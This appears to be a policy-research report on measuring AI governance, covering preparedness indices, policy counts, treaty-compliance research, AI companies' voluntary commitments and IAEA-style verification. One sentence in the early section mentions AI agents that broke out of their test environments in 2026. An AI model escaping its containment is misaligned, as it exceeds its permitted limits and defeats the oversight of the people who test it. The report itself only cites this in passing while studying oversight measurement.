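Excess deaths are deaths above the normal number for the period, whatever the recorded cause. The well-prepared country did four times worse on recorded deaths, but two and a half times better after allowing for age and missing records.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, made this kind of adjustment with real data. They found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality for their age structure, even after accounting for income. This reverses the early finding, but the result did not hold when they used the excess-death estimates of the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had also helped lead work on the index. A large study in *The Lancet* by the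 COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) also adjusted for age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of infection rates.

The index may therefore have had some predictive value, but the evidence depends on which estimates of deaths one uses. An AI index would be hard to test for similar reasons. The United States ranks first in the Oxford index and hosts most of the companies whose agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. A simple comparison of scores with recorded incidents would make readiness look dangerous, just as recorded deaths made pandemic preparedness look dangerous. A fair test would have to account for how much frontier development a country hosts and how many of its incidents become known.

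### What enters a policy count

Policy counts need no weights, since every policy counts as one, but someone still has to decide what a policy is. Stanford University's yearly AI Index counts AI laws by searching national legislation for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2023 edition covered 127 countries and counted one such law passed in 2016 and 37 in 2022. One of the 37 set up a commission to review education in the Philippines. It qualified because the text mentions the development of AI as one of the challenges for schools.

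The OECD's policy database, whose entries come largely from governments, includes strategies, funding programmes, public bodies and guidelines as well as laws. A country can therefore have many entries there and none in Stanford's count. A large total may also mean that officials update the country's entries diligently.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe several cases that show how little can be learned from a total. Singapore's governance frameworks explain good practice in detail but are voluntary. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it only lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The table applies three tests, each stricter than the last, to five instruments.

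| Instrument | In force in late 2026 | Also legislation | Also has penalties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | No | No | No |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | Yes | No | No |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| Number that pass | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

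A database of every policy ever adopted would count five. Counting only policies in force gives four, counting only legislation gives three, and counting only those with penalties gives two. Legal form is not a reliable guide to strength either. While the American order was in force, the government used it to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, which Japan's statute does not require.

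Policy counts also depend on which levels of government they include. The EU AI Act can count as one law or as 27, because it applies in every member state. A tally of national laws omits California's SB 53, although that law binds several of the world's leading developers. Anyone publishing a policy count should therefore state which levels of government it includes, what legal force an entry needs, and how it treats repealed policies.

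### Scoring provisions instead of counting them

Prabhakar and colleagues offer an alternative designed around seven countries (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU, with policy information current to 15 August 2026. An evaluator first lists all the official instruments a government had adopted by a cutoff date, including laws, strategies, guidance, institutional mandates and budgets. The evaluator then scores what this policy portfolio provides on 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social impact.

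The evaluator scores each criterion's sub-criteria from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a defined search found no relevant provision, and a 2 means that the portfolio mentions the issue but makes no specific commitment. A 3 means that there is a concrete but incomplete provision. A 4 means that the provisions are clear and cover most of the issue, and a 5 means that they are detailed and name the responsible actor, the procedure and, where relevant, the means of enforcement. The evaluator must cite the text that supports each score.

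This scoring method solves several of the problems with counting. Five vague strategies do not score as much as one clear duty, a repealed order stops counting at the next cutoff date, and a bill on schools adds nothing to the safety score. Detail and legal force have separate scores, so Singapore can score high on detail for specifying a practice and low on legal force for not making it compulsory.

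The method also has a sensible rule for missing evidence. If an evaluator cannot determine whether a provision exists, perhaps because the document is unavailable in a language the evaluator can assess, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. For example, if four of a criterion's five sub-criteria score 4, 3, 4 and 2 and the fifth is unknown, the average is 3.25, with 80% of the items scored. Giving the unknown item a 1 would have lowered the average to 2.8. The evaluator must publish the share of items scored next to the result, so readers can see when a score is based on little evidence.

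The overall score has some of the weaknesses of an index. Each category counts for 20%, divided equally among its criteria. The feasibility category has six criteria, so enforceability and institutional capacity count for 3.3% each. Innovation counts for 4% and privacy for 5%. A portfolio that scored the minimum of 1 for risk and safety and 5 in the other four categories would average 4.2. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to report category results. They allow other weights if the evaluator declares them in advance. They also acknowledge that the steps between 1 and 5 may not be equal in size, which makes any average approximate.

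The default scope is a bigger limitation for frontier models. Evaluators leave out laws below the national level unless they declare otherwise, so a standard assessment of the United States would omit California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anyone using the method to study oversight of frontier developers should include state law and report the national result separately.

Prabhakar and colleagues say that their framework does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes. The incident-reporting duty in SB 53, for example, would probably earn a 3 or a 4 however many reports California had received. They also say that several evaluators still need to test the framework on the same material, and that later research must compare its scores with evidence about implementation.

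## What a signature tells: research on treaty compliance

To learn whether signing an agreement changed a government's or company's behaviour, we have to compare what it did with what it would have done without signing, which nobody can observe. Political scientists have argued about this problem for thirty years, mostly while studying treaties on trade, money and human rights. Their methods also apply to AI agreements, and people who study those agreements can make the same mistakes.

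### The management and enforcement schools

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes hold that states comply with most of their treaties, and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. As Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) summarise the argument in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, complying is often the easiest course once officials have set up routines, governments ratify only treaties that suit their interests, and states, like people, tend to follow the law unless something prevents them. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control. They would therefore manage lapses with better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

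This view is known as the management school. Its best-known critics, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, accept in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high, but they think this is mainly because most treaties require little that states would not do anyway. They compare the management school to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts. The orchestras that rehearse much less make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have chosen easier music, just as governments choose which treaties to write and join.

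Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a treaty that limits something harmful,

*depth* = *level without the treaty* − *level the treaty allows*

with a minimum of zero. They suggest estimating the first term from the situation at signing or from the trend before it, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that a country has a tariff of 40% and joins a treaty that caps tariffs at 30% in five years' time. Judged by the situation at signing, the depth is 10 percentage points. But if the country had already been cutting its tariff by two points a year, it would have reached 30% anyway, and the depth is zero.

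Deep agreements need more enforcement because a state gains more by breaking them. In a model with two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100%, each can punish the other's cheating by suspending the treaty. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. The largest sustainable cut is about 37%, which requires a threat to suspend the treaty forever. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point matters for AI. If companies keep a promise to publish a document, that is weak evidence that they would keep a promise to delay a profitable AI model.

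### A worked example with 100 states

A selection effect makes an agreement look effective when those who join would have done what it requires anyway. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, half join a treaty that requires members to test frontier models before release.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States | 50 | 50 |
| Would test without the treaty | 40 | 5 |
| Test now that the treaty exists | 45 | 5 |
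| Share that test | 90% | 10% |

The treaty changed the behaviour of only five states. It raised the share that test by 10 percentage points among members and by 5 points among all states, from 45% to 50%. Its supporters can still truthfully report that 90% of members test, as the treaty requires, compared with 10% of other states.

The gap between members and non-members always has two parts:

*observed gap* = *effect on members* + *difference that would have existed anyway*

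Here the gap between members and non-members is 80 points. The treaty's effect accounts for 10 of those points, and selection accounts for the other 70, because 80% of members would have tested without the treaty, compared with only 10% of non-members.

A treaty with a small effect is not necessarily weak. Only ten members had anything to change, and half of them changed it. Anyone measuring the treaty's effect should report on those ten separately if they can be identified, since the other 40 provide no information about whether the treaty works.

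### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Researchers never see the second row of that table, so they have to estimate it. The most instructive attempt concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw, and the IMF neither rewards acceptance directly nor punishes countries for staying out.

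The political scientist Beth Simmons published the first large study in 2000, using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. After adjusting for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, Simmons still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She argued that governments comply because breaking a public legal promise would lose them credibility with investors.

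von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that most of this was selection. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had reduced or lifted their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signature. After adjustment for other factors, countries in those four years behaved just like countries that had already signed.

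Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore used three linked equations to estimate which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments and which non-signatories do, and measured the correlation between what the equations left unexplained. If countries that were unexpectedly likely to sign were also unexpectedly unlikely to restrict payments, some unmeasured factor probably influenced both. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, which is fairly strong. With selection taken into account, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

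Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, later explained that the difficulty of joining, such as having to win a vote in parliament, screens out governments that do not intend to comply, while the consequences of breaking the treaty constrain those that joined. Behaviour that improves before signature may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments are preparing to meet its terms.

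Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein had included a variable marking the years after a country signed. This variable perfectly predicts that the country has signed, so the method has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model without the correction for selection, by setting the correlation to zero. For countries that had just restricted payments, the estimated effect was 14 points without the correction and 10 points with it. Selection therefore accounted for only about 4 points, and most of the drop from 27 points came from other choices, such as how to adjust for the time since a country's last restrictions.

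They then tried a method called matching. For 66 countries in the years around signature, they looked for non-signatories with the same record of restrictions and similar economies, trade memberships and openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The table compares all the estimates.

| Method | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
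|---|---|
| No adjustment | 50 points |
| Adjusting for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Also modelling unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Matching similar countries | 24 points in the year after signature |

The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, which includes 13. Matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Article VIII probably constrained some governments, but thirty years of data on more than a hundred countries were not enough to show precisely how much. AI agreements have a far shorter record and fewer parties that build frontier models, so their effect cannot yet be estimated precisely.

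Across the methods compared, even the largest adjusted estimate is only slightly more than half the raw gap, so simply comparing members with non-members is likely to exaggerate an agreement's effect.

### Human rights treaties and stricter monitors

Investors may punish a country that breaks a promise about payments, and trading partners can retaliate against tariffs. Human rights treaties lack this kind of enforcement, because no government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, so they are a harder test of whether a legal promise works by itself.

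In an early study from 2002, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture tended to have worse practices than countries that had not. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui then studied six UN human rights treaties, using data from 1976 to 1999. They rated governments on a five-level scale of repression, based on yearly reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Countries that had ratified more of the treaties were more repressive, even after the researchers adjusted for wealth, democracy, population and past repression. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

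Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that many governments ratify treaties for show, and that the legitimacy they gain can shield them from pressure. They also found that repression was lower in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. In their view, treaties help indirectly, by giving activists a standard to hold governments to.

It is less clear what repressive governments would gain from this. Hathaway suggested that they hope to attract aid, trade and investment. Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, checked whether countries received more aid, new economic agreements or public praise after ratifying four human rights agreements, and found almost no evidence that they did.

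Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the measure of repression was flawed because monitors had become stricter. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse, so a government could treat its citizens better and still get the same score. The invented numbers below show how this can reverse a result. Higher scores mean better practice, and the monitors become 10 points stricter between the two years.

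| | Country that ratifies | Country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| True practice, 1985 | 60 | 60 |
| True practice, 1999 | 66 | 60 |
| Recorded score, 1985 | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded score, 1999 | 56 | 50 |

The first country improves by 6 points after ratifying, but its recorded score falls by 4. Because countries ratify more treaties over time, a study that pools all the years will tend to link ratification with repression. Comparing the two countries in 1999 gives the correct difference of 6 points, because the stricter standard lowers both scores equally.

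Some of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's results fit this explanation. When they adjusted for differences between years, the link between ratification and repression weakened and was no longer statistically significant. They also checked, in a random sample of 15 countries, whether the State Department wrote more about torture after a country ratified the convention, and found no systematic increase. But that check could not detect a monitor who wrote the same amount and judged the same facts more harshly.

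Fariss (2017) used data corrected for these changes in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* and found the reverse link, with countries that had ratified more treaties showing more respect for human rights. The corrected data are also estimates, because they rely on a statistical model of how the monitors changed. The correction also does not remove the selection problem. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, Fariss thought that governments with better practices might be more likely to ratify, that the treaty might improve practices, or that both might be true.

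Scores for AI safety could drift in the same way. A testing programme that impressed reviewers in 2023 may seem weak in 2026, because models can do more and reviewers know more about how tests fail. Anyone who publishes yearly scores should keep the original documents and regrade a sample of old ones each year, without telling the graders which year each document comes from. If the 2023 documents score 10 points lower than they did originally, the standard has become about 10 points stricter, and yearly comparisons should account for that.

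### What 224 studies found

A team led by the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman made the broadest attempt to find out which treaties work. The researchers searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, Hoffman writes in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, an article for Democracy Without Borders. They published the results in 2022, including a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of the 82 higher-quality studies.

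The team found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effects overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade agreement of the time, was associated with less.

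The team then looked at four features of treaties outside trade and finance: ways to complain, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Only enforcement was associated with better results. This supports Downs and colleagues over the management school, which relies heavily on transparency. If the finding holds for AI, agreements that only require companies to publish information will achieve little. Treaties negotiated among many countries also tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This is another reason not to treat a high membership count as a sign of strength.

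The study has several limits:

- **Missing evidence.** Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have shown no benefit because researchers have not studied them rigorously enough. Simmons puts the number of treaties in effect among three or more countries at about 3,000, far more than 224 studies could cover well.
- **Inherited errors.** A pooled result cannot be better than the studies behind it. Any that failed to deal with selection, or that used human rights scores from increasingly strict monitors, passed those errors on.
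- **Mixed outcomes.** The team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4, while an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 10 gives a Z of only 2. A larger Z therefore need not mean a larger benefit.
- **A focus on health.** The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists outcomes such as health, economic growth and trade flows. These suit trade treaties better than arms treaties, whose main benefit may be a war that never happens.

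The result about enforcement needs particular care because governments decide which treaties include it. Its estimated effect could be too high if governments accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, or too low if they add penalties where cheating is most tempting. The evidence is good enough to make enforcement a priority, but Poirier and Hoffman go too far when they conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without it are unlikely to be worth the effort.

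The team found the largest effects in studies that measured change from the moment of signature. Democracy Without Borders reports much smaller effects for ratification and none for entry into force. The team takes this as evidence that treaties work more through negotiation and social pressure than through law. But governments that sign because they have already changed course would produce the same pattern, as von Stein argued about Article VIII.

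### Whether AI companies keep their promises

Companies' voluntary commitments on AI raise the same problems. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

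A zero here means the graders found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores therefore measure disclosure more directly than behaviour. A company with excellent security that publishes little about it could score lower than a company with mediocre security that publishes a lot.

High scores would not show that the commitments had worked either. One commitment was to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangers before release. OpenAI made it in July 2023, but had already brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it that March, so the commitment had little depth for OpenAI.

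The Seoul commitments of 2024 required companies to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A count of published frameworks would have given all twelve companies full marks. The grades cover only what the companies wrote, so they do not show whether staff follow it.

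Three leading developers published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind four days before the companies signed. The summit probably did not prompt Anthropic or OpenAI to publish. It may have partly prompted Google DeepMind, if the company was preparing to sign, but Google DeepMind may have been planning to publish anyway. The dates are not enough to tell which, though internal documents about when and why the work began might be.

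#### A comparison that could show an effect

The best simple test compares how much signatories and non-signatories changed:

*effect* = (*signatories after* − *signatories before*) − (*non-signatories after* − *non-signatories before*)

Suppose signatories' safety practices score 40 before an agreement and 70 after it, while non-signatories' practices rise from 20 to 40. Signatories improved by 30 points, but non-signatories improved by 20 without signing, which leaves an effect of 10. Comparing only signatories' scores before and after the agreement, or only the two groups' scores after it, would suggest an effect of 30.

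This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the agreement. A measurer can test this by checking whether the groups' scores moved in parallel for several years beforehand. The assumption is doubtful for Seoul because, of the eight frontier developers in the earlier example, the five American ones signed at the summit and the three Chinese ones did not. Any difference could therefore be due to their countries' laws, markets or access to chips. With so few developers, a single company can also change the result. If one of the three non-signatories had improved by 50 points instead of 20, the non-signatories' average improvement would have been 30 points and the estimated effect zero.

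Laws and imitation complicate the comparison further. Improvements since August 2025 may be due to the EU's AI Act rather than the commitments. Companies that did not sign may also copy those that did, which would make the commitments look less effective than they were.

Comparing practices within each company avoids some of these problems. The measurer lists practices that the company promised and similar ones that it did not, and checks whether the promised ones improved more. If a company hires more safety staff or becomes richer, practices on both lists should improve. But companies may promise only what they were already about to do, so the measurer also needs evidence of their plans before they signed.

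The most informative cases are those in which a company has a strong reason to break its promise. A company that tests its models when it has plenty of time may simply be following its usual routine. The evidence is much stronger if it finds a serious danger shortly before a competitor's launch, delays its own release, and has records showing that it did so because of its commitment. A measurer should count how often such conflicts arose as well as how often the company kept its word, because promises kept without any conflict reveal little about whether the commitment affected the company's behavior.

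The White House accord of September 2026 gives researchers a chance to collect the missing evidence. If they record before the 31 December deadline which of the six companies already have internal safety teams and outside auditors, and what those teams and auditors are allowed to do, they can later tell how much the deadline changed.

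## Setting a standard of detection: arms control verification

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a party is doing what it agreed to do. Arms inspectors have spent decades learning how to do this, and it is easier than determining whether a treaty changed a state's behaviour.

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system of arms control verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It plans this work around how large a violation its inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Such a standard makes it possible to test whether a country is covered.

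### Quantity, time and probability

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built the plants, tested the processes and made all the other components.

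| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched if it contains at least 20% of it.

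The conversion time determines how soon inspectors have to notice a diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. One inspection a year might be enough for low-enriched uranium. But a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts more than eleven months before the next inspection.

The detection probability is the chance that inspectors pick at least one falsified item and recognise it as false. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much assurance it needs.

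These figures are conventions, and people can dispute them. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. But once governments accept a figure, anyone can work out whether an inspection plan meets it.

### How many sites to inspect

Suppose that a state declares *N* sites and has falsified *d* of them. If inspectors visit *n* sites at random, each falsified site has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping a visit, and the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's formula:

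*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)), rounded up

If 4 of 200 declared sites are falsified and inspectors want a 90% chance of detection, *b* is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, so *n* is 200 × 0.438, or 88 inspections after rounding up. If only one site is falsified, inspectors have to visit 180.

| Falsified sites out of 200 | Inspections for a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
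|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 4 | 11 | 32 | 88 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 42 |

The inspectors don't know how many items a state has falsified, so the IAEA derives *d* from the significant quantity. If a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg, so *d* is 4. If each container held 8 kg, *d* would be 1 and the inspectors would have to check 180. Without an agreed significant quantity, the inspectors could not calculate how many items to check.

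The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified item they check. If they recognise only 70%, the 88 inspections give a 77% chance of detection instead of 90%. A state can also make recognition harder by taking 40 grams from each of the 200 containers, which yields the same 8 kg as emptying four. Every container would then be short by only 2%, which a quick radiation check would probably miss. The IAEA therefore divides its samples between quick methods that reveal an empty container and precise ones that reveal a small shortfall.

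Plants that process powders and liquids pose a further problem, because their accounts never balance exactly. Suppose the accounts have a standard error of 2 kg and inspectors accept a 1% risk of a false alarm. They would raise an alarm at an apparent loss of about 4.7 kg and have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss of 8 kg. With a standard error of 4 kg, the alarm threshold rises to 9.3 kg and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss falls to 37%. If inspectors visited both plants equally often, an index that counted visits would give them the same score.

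### Iraq and the undeclared sites

The formula covers only the sites on a state's declared list, not those the state has left off. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Inspecting every declared item would not have revealed it.

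The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and some kinds of waste, and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a clean cloth and analyse the dust, since particles a thousandth of a millimetre across can reveal what people have handled in a building. The Protocol also allows sampling across wide areas, but only after the agency's board has approved the method and its procedures.

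The IAEA now analyses the plausible routes by which each state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel or building a hidden plant. This matters for measurement because a state that wants to cheat will look for the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting diversion at declared sites and a 10% chance of finding a secret plant, the average is 50%, but a state that knows these odds can build the plant and face only a 10% risk of detection.

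### Several coverage figures from one agency

The IAEA publishes a yearly statement of what it could conclude about each group of states. The Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

| What the figure counts | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA applied safeguards | 190 | 100% |
| The state has a comprehensive agreement, covering all its peaceful nuclear material | 182 | 96% |
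| It also has the Additional Protocol | 138 | 73% |
| The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 | 39% |

The total leaves out North Korea, where the agency did no safeguards work. It includes the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, although inspectors there check only selected civilian facilities.

The conclusion about all nuclear material requires both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol. It means the agency found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For the other 63 states with both agreements, the agency could conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

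Falling short of the highest category is therefore not evidence of cheating. Ukraine missed it because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its nuclear material, as the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board. The agency drew no conclusion for 11 states, down from 15 in 2024, which still use an old version of the simplified rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. The board identified that version as a weakness in 2005.

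Iran is a more serious case. After the military attacks of June 2025, inspectors could not verify the nuclear material at several facilities, including highly enriched uranium. The IAEA drew no conclusion about that material, but did conclude that the declared material at unaffected facilities had stayed in peaceful use. In June 2026 its director general told the board that inspectors had had no access to key facilities for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). The agency estimates that turning highly enriched uranium compounds into bomb parts takes one to three weeks, so after almost a year without access it was far from meeting its standard for timely detection.

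That does not prove that Iran diverted anything. According to the agency's June report to its board (IAEA 2026), it had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it "would not be able to conclude that there had been no diversion". A measure of AI oversight likewise needs to distinguish between finding a violation, finding no sign of one after a proper search, and being unable to search.

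The IAEA also publishes figures on its activity. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verification visits, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These figures measure the amount of work done but not the detection probability, which also depends on where the cameras are and how well inspectors can recognise a falsified item.

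### The bans on biological weapons and nuclear tests

Two other treaties show how far membership and verification can come apart.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1975 | No |
| Membership | More than 180 states | More than 170 ratifications, but not all of those it needs |
| Means of checking | No verification body | About 300 monitoring stations and laboratories |
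| Record | The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme as a member | The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests |

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty's official documents. Its secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Throughout that time, the Soviet Union would have counted as covered in a tally of the convention's members.

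The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States, China and several others have not. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. The designers wanted the network to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, a threshold that serves the same purpose as the "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards. But much smaller tests may go undetected, and the treaty's organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

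Politics explains only part of the difference. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in equipment that also makes vaccines. When the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the biological convention in 2001, it argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI development resembles biology more than nuclear testing in this respect, since training a model produces no signal as distinctive as an explosion.

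### How much verification is enough

In the 1970s, American officials called verification "adequate" if it would reveal cheating on a scale that threatened the country's security, early enough for the United States to respond. Critics thought this standard tolerated too many small violations. The Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead, though the test was not always stricter. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. Secretary of State James Baker later added that effective verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

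The choice of standard has a large effect on cost. If cheating at 10 of 200 sites would be militarily significant but cheating at fewer would not, 42 inspections give a 90% chance of catching a significant violation. A government that considers cheating at even one site unacceptable needs 180 inspections for the same chance. Small violations matter because they may be an early sign that a state intends to break the agreement, but a government that insists on finding every one may end up with no agreement and therefore no inspections.

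Even very good detection may not deter violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position the injured country would have had without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He returned to the consequences of detection the next year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection – What?" (Iklé, 1961).

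Suppose inspectors detect 90% of violations, but other governments act on only 10% of those. A violator then has a 9% chance of facing any consequences. If inspectors detected only half of all violations and governments acted on 80% of them, the chance would be 40%. In the first case, even perfect inspection would raise the chance only to 10%, because governments so rarely act on what inspectors find.

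Governments often have reasons not to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That reading of the record is partisan, but the incentive is real, because a government that has invested heavily in an agreement may prefer to treat a violation as ambiguous. Anyone measuring verification should therefore record what happened after each known violation, as well as how many the inspectors found. Penalties for AI developers raise the same issue.

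### Why states resist being seen

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often do not welcome better monitoring, even if it would make agreements safer. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same access can reveal information that would help an enemy. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

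In their model, one state could secretly arm while another monitors it. If the first state has not opened itself to inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is what the first state expects to lose from cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. *G* is the benefit of obtaining the weapon, *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces it, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war. *τ* is the chance that the other state notices the work before it succeeds, and *δ* is slightly below 1 because future gains count for less than present ones.

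With invented values of *G* = 8, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *δ* = 0.95, the expected gain from cheating is 0.56, and the agreement can hold if *τ* is at least 22%. If the agreement saves half as much (*S* = 1), *τ* must be at least 54%. A detection probability that is sufficient for one agreement may therefore be too low for another, depending on what each side stands to gain or lose.

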